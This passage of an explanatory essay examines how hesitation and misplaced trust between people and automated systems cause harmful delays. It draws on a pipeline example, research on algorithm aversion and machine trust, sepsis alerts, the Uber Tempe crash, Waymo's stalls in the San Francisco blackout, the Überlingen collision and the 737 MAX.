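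The two operators act differently when they also see a leak. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, as they were at first in the pipeline example, the operator who neglects the alarm still does nothing. The operator who counts the curves twice puts the probability of a leak at 0.97 and closes the line. This operator would close it even without an alarm, estimating the probability at 0.65 when it is only 0.18. Overconfidence can therefore cause a stall in one case and a hasty error in another. The detector's track record would help the first operator, while the second would learn more from a record of their own mistakes.

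Krass quotes Moehring as saying that the radiologists also acted as if their information did not overlap with the AI's. This was an error separate from distrust, because the AI was analyzing the same X-ray and much of what it reported was information they already had. Its predictions made them more accurate when it was confident, but when it was uncertain they did worse than with no prediction. Persuading them to give the AI more weight might therefore not have been enough, and could have done harm when the AI was uncertain.

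### After an error or a lost connection

People who see a machine make a mistake can lose more trust in it than the mistake warrants. Dreslin and Baweja summarise five experiments from 2015, with over 2,000 participants, on forecasts of graduate students' performance and of airline passenger numbers. The human adviser's forecasts had 15% to 29% more error than the algorithm's in the first task, and 90% to 97% more in the second. Participants chose to follow the human even after seeing the algorithm do better. The researchers attributed this to algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust algorithms after seeing them make mistakes.

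Dreslin and Baweja suggest that people may expect a computer always to be right, and are more willing to forgive a colleague who makes a mistake and intends to improve. They also suggest that blaming the machine may relieve people of some guilt for a bad outcome. These explanations are plausible, but only three studies met the criteria for their systematic review. One of them points to a more hopeful pattern. In a simulated drinking-glass factory, 30 people used an automatic monitor to help them decide whether glasses were faulty. Their trust began below the monitor's accuracy and moved closer to it with repeated use.

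A machine can also lose trust by failing to respond. In *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues (2024) asked 22 people, including a police officer and a firefighter, to search a large room for imaginary gas leaks with two wheeled robots. The participants scanned codes with a tablet. Half of the codes showed damaged pipework, which required the participant to call a robot and wait while it scanned a second code. Half of the participants lost contact with the robots from the third minute to the sixth. During that time, the tablet showed "Possible communications problem", and each call brought the reply "Robot is unavailable".

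The participants who lost contact reported lower trust afterwards than those with working communications. They sent about 18 messages to one robot and 17 to the other, compared with 7 and 5, and took 8 minutes 28 seconds to finish, compared with 6 minutes 15 seconds.

The measured time includes the three-minute outage, and a person who needs a robot that cannot respond will lose time however much they trust it, so those extra 2 minutes 13 seconds shouldn't be attributed to distrust. The extra messages may also just be repeated calls. When contact returned, the participants went back to the unfinished work and still used the robots, whatever they thought of them by then. The number of joint scans did not differ significantly between the groups.

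The interviews show more of how doubt develops. Most participants who got no answer first tried the other robot, while one stood still and kept pressing the button. One participant suspected a signal problem or a robot busy with another task, but after three or four failures began to wonder about its integrity. Others found the robots rude or selfish. Some regained part of their trust when the robots responded again, and one called this going back to "half trust". But Milivojevic and colleagues surveyed trust only before and after the task, so they could not trace how it fell and recovered. Two experimenters were also secretly steering the robots, which seemed more independent than they were.

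### Blaming the wrong adviser

When two machines give advice, people have to work out which one to doubt after a failure. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this with a naval battle game. Each player had five aircraft to divide between defending a carrier and attacking the enemy's. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft should defend, and another recommended how many should attack. Every minute, the player had 30 seconds to make a decision while the battle continued. A game lasted up to seven minutes and ended with a score. The analysis covers 26 people, who each played six games.

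Neither adviser was ideal, but the defensive advice hurt players' scores more. The defence adviser favoured sending several aircraft as soon as the enemy arrived, whereas players scored best when they sent defenders late and gradually. The timing of the attack affected scores less, yet after a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late, even when they left their defensive strategy unchanged. Parakh and Feigh conclude that the players blamed the wrong part of the advice.

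The evidence for this is indirect, because Parakh and Feigh inferred blame from how people played and did not analyse the questionnaires in which players rated each adviser. They note that a player who had just lost badly might also delay the attack to keep aircraft in reserve, without having any view on which adviser was at fault. The "best" defence was only the one that had scored highest in these games. Every player had the same 30 seconds, so the games can't show what effect time pressure had.

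If Parakh and Feigh are right, operators in a control room with several warning systems may distrust the wrong one after a fault, a problem that better alarms won't solve. If the pressure sensor fails, for example, they might start double-checking the gas detector. They would then respond late to good warnings without being any more careful about bad ones.

### Why a supervisor may never find out

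*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) shows mathematically that experience may not correct such errors, even if the supervisor starts with no prejudice against the machine. In the model, a supervisor repeatedly decides whether to act, for example by performing a biopsy, and is unsure whether the machine's judgement is better or worse than their own. A biopsy reveals whether the machine was right. If the supervisor decides against one, they don't find out, and their opinion of the machine doesn't change.

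In the pipeline example, suppose the operator does not know whether the detector is good or poor. A good detector catches 90% of leaks and sounds on 5% of healthy readings, while a poor one catches 80% and sounds on 20%. This one is actually good. A crew inspects the pipe after every shutdown and at no other time. As before, one in 40 suspicious readings comes from a leak, and a missed leak costs 20 times as much as a needless shutdown.

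If the alarm sounds and the crew finds a leak, the odds that the detector is good rise by a factor of 90/80, or 1.125. If the crew finds nothing, the odds fall by a factor of 20/5, or 4. One false alarm cancels almost twelve correct ones. Because leaks are rare, about two in three alarms are false even with the good detector. An operator who starts out 90% sure that the detector is good will be only 69% sure after the first false alarm. The detector is also correctly silent on hundreds of healthy readings, but these don't raise the operator's trust because the crew doesn't inspect the pipe when there is no alarm.

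The operator's best rule depends on how sure they are of the detector. With these numbers, an operator who is more than about 83% sure of it should follow it regardless of the pressure curves. One who is less than about 12% sure should follow the curves regardless of the detector. In between, the operator should close the line only if both indicate a leak.

Further false alarms push the operator's belief down through this middle range. Below 12% it starts to recover, because the operator now closes the line based on the curves alone. When the crew then finds a healthy pipe and the detector had stayed silent, the detector gets credit. But once the belief climbs back above 12%, the operator requires agreement again, and the belief tends to fall.

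de Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this never settles if cases that need action are rare enough. In the pipeline example, "rare enough" means that leaks cause fewer than about 40% of suspicious readings. The supervisor then "hesitates forever", in the sense of repeatedly overruling a better machine without ever dismissing it. This is hesitation from one case to the next, and the model has no deadline in it. It would turn into stalls wherever, as in the middle range here, doubt makes the operator wait for both reports to agree.

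The opposite failure is also possible in the model. If cases that need action are common enough, there is some chance that the supervisor will become permanently convinced that the machine is better than they are, even though it is worse.

The argument applies to real supervisors to the extent that they ignore the cases they haven't checked. The good detector sounds on about 7% of suspicious readings and the poor one on more than 21%, so an operator who counted the alarms could soon tell them apart. The supervisor in the model doesn't count them. A busy person may well not count them either, but that is an assumption about people that a proof cannot test.

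In ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023), a press release on the research, Gurkan recommends learning from the machine constantly, not just selectively. For the pipeline, this could mean sending the crew to a random sample of the places where nobody closed the line. In Copenhagen, the cardiac arrest registry could similarly show dispatchers which of the alerts they ignored were real.

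### Does a late response to a sepsis alert cost lives?

The best-known estimate of the harm from delay comes from a study of the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which monitors hospital patients for signs of sepsis. According to the news site TechNewsLit, the system followed nearly 591,000 emergency department encounters at five hospitals in the Baltimore and Washington region from April 2018 to September 2020. The analysis focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. Clinicians confirmed about 4,200 of the alerts within three hours and nearly 2,700 later.

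*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that, after adjustment for differences between the patients, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the group with prompt confirmation (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%. If the delay caused all of this difference, prompt confirmation in the other group would have prevented roughly 90 deaths.

But the study can't establish that it did, because it didn't assign patients at random to a prompt or a late response. The two groups may have differed in other ways that affect survival. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* gives the example of a small or overwhelmed care team, which might confirm alerts late and also treat patients less well. Its patients would then do worse with or without the alert. Unusual symptoms could have a similar effect by making sepsis harder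 to recognise and treat. However, if clinicians respond fastest to the patients who look sickest, a simple comparison would understate the benefit of speed.

Roy Adams, a co-author of the study who specialises in causal inference, told Freethink that the team had tried to control for as many factors as possible. They adjusted for how the patients presented and how ill they were, which makes the result more credible, but they could adjust only for recorded factors. Clinicians may also confirm an alert late for reasons other than doubt.

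Other research on sepsis alerts is encouraging but has similar limits. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies of mortality and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with an alert system (confidence interval 9% to 29%). Where studies compare a hospital before and after it introduced alerts, other improvements in care at the same time could explain some of the difference.

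*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review of machine-learning alerts in emergency care, covers 11 studies, of which only three looked beyond diagnostic accuracy to results in practice. One was a trial in Thailand that randomly assigned clusters of patients to an alert or usual care. With the alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% without it. Unlike the Copenhagen result, this is good evidence that an alert can speed up treatment. The trial doesn't measure the harm caused by hesitation, because it randomised the alert and not how quickly clinicians responded to it.

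## How can a machine doubt a person, or itself?

In the pipeline example, the software doubted the operator only because an engineer had set a number to 1.5. Real machines hold back for more varied reasons. Some follow fixed rules that limit or question what a person does, and some use a person's behaviour to estimate how far to rely on them. A machine may also be unsure of its own judgement and wait for a person to decide, which is why driverless taxis stood still in San Francisco's intersections in December 2025.

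### Rules that limit or question a person's input

Airbus airliners with electronic controls have one of the simplest rules. In normal operation, the flight computers prevent the aircraft from banking beyond 67 degrees, however far the pilot pushes the sidestick. Engineers call this flight envelope protection. Boeing's 777 has a softer version. Its controls push back as the bank steepens, but a determined pilot can go further. Neither rule depends on who is flying. The Airbus computers block a steeper bank whether the pilot has panicked or has a good reason for it.

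A hard limit causes little delay because the computers can apply it without human input. Driver monitoring instead checks whether the person is paying attention. A camera tracks the driver's eyes, and the car sounds a warning if they leave the road for more than a set time. Some cars slow down and stop if the driver doesn't respond. The system measures gaze as a proxy for attention, so a driver who looks at the road while thinking about something else will pass.

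Driverless cars also check the advice they get from their companies' remote staff. Waymo, the largest such company in the United States, described its system in a February 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). Its cars send questions to remote staff, who can answer or suggest a path but do not steer. The driving software then decides whether to use the reply. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. All seven companies that the senator questioned said their cars would ignore dangerous advice, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

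This check should work well when the car's sensors plainly contradict the advice, but it is less useful when the car has asked for help because its sensor readings were inconclusive.

### Estimating how far to rely on a person

Fixed rules treat everyone alike, but researchers who work on artificial trust want a machine to estimate how likely a particular person is to succeed at a particular task. Ali, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues built a model that makes this estimate and uses it to divide work between a person and a robot (*Heterogeneous human-robot task allocation based on artificial trust*, 2022).

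The model starts with the task's difficulty, rated from 0 to 1 for each skill required, and a probable range for the person's skill. Trust is the probability that the person will succeed. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the task requires one skill, and the person succeeds if their skill is at least equal to the difficulty. The software has no data on a new pipeline operator, so the operator's skill is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. For a pressure curve of difficulty 0.6, trust is therefore 0.4.

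Each result narrows the range. If the operator correctly reads a curve of difficulty 0.5, the range becomes 0.5 to 1, and trust for the 0.6 curve rises to 0.8. If the operator then misreads a curve of difficulty 0.8, the range becomes 0.5 to 0.8, and trust falls to about 0.67. (Ali and colleagues allow for lucky and unlucky results, so their estimates move more gradually.)

To assign the task, the software scores each person or machine by multiplying trust by the value of success and subtracting the cost of using them. Suppose a correct reading is worth 10 and the operator's time costs 2. The software reads such curves correctly 60% of the time, at a cost of 1, so its score is 5. The operator scores 6 before the mistake and about 4.7 after it. After one mistake by the operator on a hard curve, the software therefore assigns an easier curve to itself instead of to the operator.

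In simulations, this method earned a human-robot pair more than the alternatives that Ali and colleagues tried. But the simulations didn't include the resentment a real operator might feel at losing work. Also, once the software takes over these curves, it gets no more evidence about how well the operator reads them. The operator could improve without the estimate changing, much as de Véricourt and Gurkan's supervisor never learns about the cases nobody checks.

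A machine can't rely on a skilled person who won't do the task. In *How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?*, Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024) therefore count both ability and willingness as parts of trustworthiness. They looked for observable signs of each in an online game with 54 participants. Signs of ability, benevolence and integrity had some influence, but the participants' strategy and their weighing of costs and benefits mattered more. This makes it hard for a machine to infer willingness from behaviour, because an operator who ignores a request may have sensibly decided that another pipeline is more urgent.

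A person's willingness may also depend on how well the machine performs. In *Exploring the Effect of Automation Failure on the Human's Trustworthiness in Human-Agent Teamwork* (Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues, 2023), participants worked with an automated partner in a simulated house move. When the partner failed, participants trusted it less and became less trustworthy themselves.

This finding suggests a loop when combined with the proposition in Centeio Jorge's Delft dissertation that a machine's trust in a person affects the person's trust in it. The machine fails, the person cooperates less, the machine lowers its estimate of the person, and the person then trusts it even less. The experiment supports the first part of this loop. It did not test the last part, which a spiral of mutual distrust would depend on, because it varied whether the automation failed but not how much the automation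 trusted the participant.

### The freezing robot problem

A machine can stall without estimating a person's competence. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, studied the freezing robot problem, which arises when a robot has to cross a crowd. The robot predicts where each person will walk and rejects any path on which a collision is too likely. If the crowd is dense enough, it rejects every path and stands still, even though people are getting through the same crowd.

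Suppose ten people each have a 2% chance of getting in the robot's way on a given path, and the robot accepts a total risk of at most 5%. If the ten chances are independent, the total risk is about 18%, which is too high for the robot to take that path. If the other paths are no better, the robot stays where it is.

Trautman and Krause argue that a robot gets stuck in a crowd because it assumes that nobody will react to it, when in real crowds people make room for each other. Predicting each person's movements more precisely would not fix this, because even perfect predictions could leave the robot stuck if they showed people filling every gap.

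Their model therefore predicts the robot's path and everyone else's together. It starts with separate predictions, then gives less weight to any combination in which two paths come too close. In most of the combinations that remain likely, everybody gives way a little, and the robot follows the path it has in the most likely one. In the invented crowd, if people step aside nine times out of ten, the risk falls to about 2% and the robot can move.

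Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2015), in *Robot navigation in dense human crowds*, tested the idea in a university cafeteria over 488 runs. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative one, so in this setting the more trusting planner was also safer. But the cooperative planner still relies on people to step aside, and somebody looking at a phone may not.

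### The second before braking in Tempe

Engineers who expect false alarms may program a machine to wait before it acts on its own detections. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

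The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, then suppressed braking for one second.

Uber had added this pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The pause gave the software time to verify the hazard or find another path, and the operator time to take over. If hard braking could still prevent a collision after the pause, the car would brake hard. Otherwise, it would sound a warning and slow gradually. The warning came 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator, who had been looking at her phone, touched the steering wheel just before the car hit Herzberg.

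The car was travelling at about 43 miles per hour, so it covered about 19 metres during the one-second pause. Braking hard from the start of the pause would probably not have stopped it in time, though it would have reduced the speed of the impact. The software's failure to track Herzberg over the previous four seconds was therefore probably the bigger problem. Uber later removed the pause.

Uber's engineers distrusted the software's alarms and relied on the operator to catch real dangers, while the operator relied on the software and stopped watching the road, so this was not mutual distrust. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, so preventing a crash depended almost entirely on the operator.

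### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service, Waymo (2026) said its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. But in some cases a car sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and waited for the answer. This was a consent rule, with staying put as the default.

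According to Waymo, some traffic signals were dark by noon, but its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above their usual number. Answers took longer, and some cars waited at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking its cars or calling them back to their depots.

The city's records suggest there were problems earlier. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of several city departments, reports that firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. found a Waymo car in the way and had to move it. Emergency dispatchers began calling Waymo's hotline for first responders at around 3 p.m. These early cases show that some cars were already obstructing emergency work, but not that they were waiting for confirmation.

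Later a stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire near Grant Avenue. A dispatcher called Waymo about the second car at 5:43 p.m. and was still on hold ten minutes later. Meanwhile, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire truck on Grant Avenue, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline, which took more than two and a half hours in total, including one that lasted 53 minutes.

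The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. One likely reason is that cars returning to the depots still had to cross dark intersections in heavy traffic. SFMTA acknowledges that it can't easily separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout, but it also believes its busy staff left many incidents unrecorded.

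### What the figures count

Waymo's filing lists 1,593 stoppages in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The commission defines a stoppage as a stop of at least two minutes in which the car can't proceed without outside help. Some later accounts wrongly present this as the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) makes the same mistake in its summary of a city hearing in March. Waymo had 829 cars operating in the area during those hours, an average of about two stoppages per car.

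The count also isn't the number of unanswered requests. Waymo says it may include cars held up by congestion or other drivers, and that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car really needed help. In more than 96% of the stoppages, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo has not published how long the stoppages lasted, so we can't tell how many were two-minute waits and how many were much longer.

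The figure of some 60 vehicles refers to cars that people had to retrieve. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks made 62 retrievals and that first responders moved a car in two cases. The total of 64 matches the city's upper estimate from the percentages in Waymo's filing. SFCTA gives at least 63, and *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports more than 60. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* describes the 63 as cars stopped in intersections, but this is probably wrong, because Waymo's total includes cars parked out of the way of traffic. The exact number remains slightly uncertain because the city documented at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars, while Waymo knew of two.

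Many more crossings succeeded. In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the blackout, Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. This is good evidence that the cars could handle such intersections, but it doesn't show how often they did so without help, because the total may include crossings that followed a confirmation.

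The number of remote staff on duty that night is not public. The often-quoted figure of about 70 comes from Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) and is the number on duty worldwide at any given time, as of 17 February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If the number was similar in December and all 70 had dealt only with San Francisco, each would have had about 12 of the 829 cars. They also had other cities to serve, but the 829 cars may not all have been on the road at once.

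### Backlog or lost coverage?

The answers may have come late because remote staff had too many requests or because the blackout cut the cars' mobile connection. Early reports made the second explanation plausible. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout had knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals. On 22 December, a Waymo spokesperson attributed some of the delays to the scale of the outage and "its impact on local connectivity", according to a San Francisco Standard article reposted by LightSource. CBS News later said outright that the cars had lost contact with their base.

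In its blog post of 23 December, Waymo blamed a "concentrated spike" in requests that created a backlog, and did not mention connectivity. The January filing also gave the volume of requests as the reason for the slow responses. Waymo has an interest in how people see the failure, but this account doesn't obviously flatter the company, since a failure of the mobile network would have been easier to blame on somebody else.

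The timing somewhat supports a backlog over lost connections. Some signals had been dark since noon, but Waymo says the serious delays began at about 5 p.m., when requests surged. The cars' design also fits a backlog better. Waymo told Senator Markey that a car that loses contact with remote staff can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. If that worked as intended, lost connections should have left cars parked at the kerb more often than standing in intersections. The high share of cars that eventually drove on does less to distinguish the two explanations, since either a late answer or a restored connection would have let them go.

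The backlog was therefore probably the main cause. Poor coverage could have made it worse, for example by slowing the video that staff needed before answering. Waymo could settle the question by publishing when each request left the car, when it reached staff and when the answer arrived.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggests other possibilities, which he labels as speculation. The cars might have rejected the advice they received, or Waymo might have managed the queue badly, so that delays grew faster than the staff shortage alone would explain. Photographs also showed some robotaxis blocking others, so answering one car's request might not have freed it until the car in front moved. Waymo's filing neither confirms nor rules out these ideas.

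### Caution that everyone needed at once

This happened because the cars were cautious and the remote staff were overloaded, not because they distrusted each other. The cars relied so heavily on human answers that they waited for one even where they might have crossed safely without it. There is also no evidence that the staff ignored requests because they doubted the cars.

Waymo says the confirmation rule dates from early deployment and worked during smaller outages. The rule made sense for a small fleet, where an occasional unnecessary question takes a few seconds of somebody's time. In a blackout, hundreds of cars can send questions about the same thing within minutes, and a staffing plan based on ordinary days will fail. Waiting times rise steeply once requests approach the rate at which people can answer them, according to the queue formula from the pipeline example.

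Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. He thought Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as its cars began having problems. He seems right about the suspension, but the confirmation rule was part of the system's design, and because of that rule a staff shortage led to blocked intersections.

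Waymo has since made changes that reduce its cars' need to request help. According to its filing, staff now receive an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and the company can mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context. Wang reports that Waymo's director of product management told the city hearing that in a regionwide outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights. One message to the fleet can thus replace many separate answers, but a mistake in that message would also affect many cars at once.

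The company also said it had improved staffing for major incidents, but would not tell the hearing how many people it had added. Since July 2026, a California law, AB 1777, has required operators to let first responders reach a human within 30 seconds. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules to go further and require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures.

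These changes target dark traffic lights, but cars can get stuck for many other reasons. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in traffic after a fireworks display on 4 July 2026, and some ran out of power. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its San Francisco service again in November after several cars failed to get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Neither report gives slow answers from remote staff as a cause, so these incidents don't show that the fix for blackouts failed.

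### When the answer is wrong

Waiting for a person helps only if the person is right. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A staff member in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. These are preliminary findings from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), and the investigation has not yet determined the probable cause.

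*Remote Back Seat Operators* argues that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. That seems fair, although the assurance may hold better for some kinds of advice than for others. When a person suggests a path, the car's sensors can show that a cyclist is about to enter it. In this case, the car had asked a person to interpret the scene, and it apparently gave the answer more weight than whatever had made it stop.

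Waymo could require an answer from a second person whenever the first answer would lead a car to pass something that might be a school bus. That would delay the car by a few seconds in a case like the one in Austin. Applying the same rule to every dark signal on 20 December would have doubled the number of answers needed from staff who were already too slow.

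## What happens when person and machine undo each other's actions?

A joint decision can come too late even when both sides act without hesitating, unlike in San Francisco, where the driverless cars stood still because they were waiting for people. Suppose the valve in the chemical plant moves by 5% of its range per second. The software spends ten seconds closing it, then the operator, who sees production falling, spends eight seconds opening it. Each round therefore closes the valve by only 10% of its range. After five rounds, which take ninety seconds, it is still half open and gas is reaching the furnace.

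*Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?* (Matthews, Cumings and colleagues, 2026) cites a definition from control theory under which a conflict lasts as long as a person's input differs from the one the machine expects. By this definition, a driver and a steering assistant that steer for different lines through a bend are in conflict, usually without harm. A conflict is more likely to use up the available time when three conditions hold together. The first is that both sides can move the same control, or at least the same vehicle. The second is that neither has information about why the other is acting, so each treats the other's input as a mistake to correct. The third is that they follow no common rule for whose input prevails.

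Removing one condition may be enough to stop person and machine from undoing each other's actions. In the plant, a display that showed why the software closed the valve might stop the operator from reopening it. A rule that the valve must stay closed for two minutes after it is shut might also work, even if the operator never learned the reason.

### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

Two aircraft collided at night near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. One was a Tupolev Tu-154M carrying passengers from Moscow to Barcelona, and the other was a Boeing 757 carrying freight to Brussels. Both were flying at 36,000 feet on paths that crossed at right angles, and a controller in Zurich was responsible for both.

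BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German inquiry, describes a controller with too much to do. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. He was guiding a third aircraft from a second workstation, and a telephone fault took up his time. Maintenance work had also disabled the usual visual conflict warning on his screen. To keep the prescribed separation, he needed to give the Tupolev's crew the instruction to descend no later than 21:33:49, but he gave it a minute after that.

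Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of air traffic control. It first warns the crew about nearby traffic. If the danger continues, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
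| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller starts telling the crew to descend | |
| 21:34:56 | The controller finishes, the pilot pushes the nose down, and TCAS calls "climb" | TCAS calls "descend" |
| 21:34:58 | | The captain has switched off the autopilot and is starting down |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS calls for a faster descent |
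| 21:35:19 | | The crew reports a "TCAS descent" to Zurich |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS calls for a faster climb | |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

Either plan would probably have worked alone. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed well below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. If the Tupolev had climbed or stayed level, the Boeing's descent would have separated them by several hundred feet or more. Because both aircraft descended, they were less than 100 feet apart in height eight seconds before the collision and sinking at almost the same rate.

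TCAS can't move the controls, so this isn't a pure case of a person and a machine undoing each other's actions. Its plan took effect only through the Boeing's captain. In the Tupolev, the pilot flying briefly reversed his own input, pushing the control column, pulling it six seconds later, and pushing it again three seconds after that. BFU considers that he may have been reacting late to TCAS, but thinks he was adjusting his rate of descent.

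The conflict continued partly because TCAS took no account of the controller's instruction and the controller had no display of TCAS advisories. He depended on a radio report, which the Boeing's crew made 23 seconds after the advisory. The copilot had been in the lavatory, the captain was flying alone, and the frequency was busy. Both pilots began speaking at once while the third aircraft was calling on the controller's other frequency, and he didn't hear the report.

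### Did the Tupolev's crew distrust TCAS?

BFU found no sign of a TCAS malfunction in either aircraft, but distrust may have contributed to the conflict. When TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb, the copilot, who had no official duties on that flight, said, "It says climb." The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down." BFU offers three possible reasons for the instructor's decision: high expectations of air traffic control, reservations about letting TCAS overrule a controller, or too little knowledge of TCAS to realise that the other crew would normally receive the opposite instruction. BFU could not determine which applied, or whether several did.

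Only the reservations would strictly count as distrust of the machine, and they may have concerned its authority more than its accuracy. The BFU also assumes that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first, which suggests the instructor didn't reject TCAS in general. He had two conflicting instructions and had already acted on the controller's, which was spoken urgently and repeated. The controller also wrongly told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right, so the instructor looked in the wrong direction.

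There is somewhat better evidence that the crew did not understand the system. They had studied TCAS in theory but had never practised with it in a simulator, and the airline said its pilots had not experienced a TCAS event in flight. A resolution advisory indicates what the other aircraft is likely to do, so manoeuvring against it is much more dangerous than ignoring it. A pilot who does not know this, and sees TCAS only as another source of information about the traffic, may reasonably follow the controller instead.

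The manuals did not make up for this gap in knowledge, because they contradicted themselves. The Tupolev's operations manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory, yet it also described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, but told pilots to follow its advisories even when they differed from a controller's clearance. International rules left pilots free to use their best judgement. The BFU therefore listed unclear and contradictory regulations among the systemic causes of the accident, and these seem to explain it better than distrust alone.

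### Which instruction comes first?

In October 2002, BFU recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) require pilots to follow a TCAS resolution advisory unless doing so would be too dangerous, even if a controller gave a contrary instruction before, during or after it. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, similarly held that advisories take precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground. According to *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* on Code7700, a pilot's website, ICAO now agrees that pilots should put TCAS before the controller.

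A crew can follow the rule without working out whether TCAS or the controller is right, and without trusting TCAS more than the controller. The rule's value depends largely on both crews following it. A crew that obeys TCAS while the other crew obeys a controller may end up worse off than if neither had TCAS, as the Boeing's crew did.

A rule about which instruction pilots should follow also leaves the controller unaware of what they are doing. Under international procedures, controllers were already not supposed to redirect an aircraft after its crew had reported a TCAS manoeuvre, but at Überlingen the report never reached the controller. BFU therefore recommended in 2004 that ICAO start developing an automatic link to send TCAS advisories to controllers.

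### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the two 737 MAX accidents, the pilots and the software moved the horizontal stabiliser in opposite directions. The stabiliser is the small wing at the tail, and its angle pushes the aircraft's nose up or down. Pilots adjust it, or "trim" the aircraft, with electric switches on the control column. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which trimmed the nose down automatically if a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the airflow.

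MCAS read only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. It could trim the nose down for about nine seconds. A pilot could interrupt it with the trim switches, but if the sensor still gave a high reading five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming, MCAS started again. On earlier 737s, pilots could also stop automatic nose-down trim by pulling back on the column, but Boeing disabled this override for when MCAS was active.

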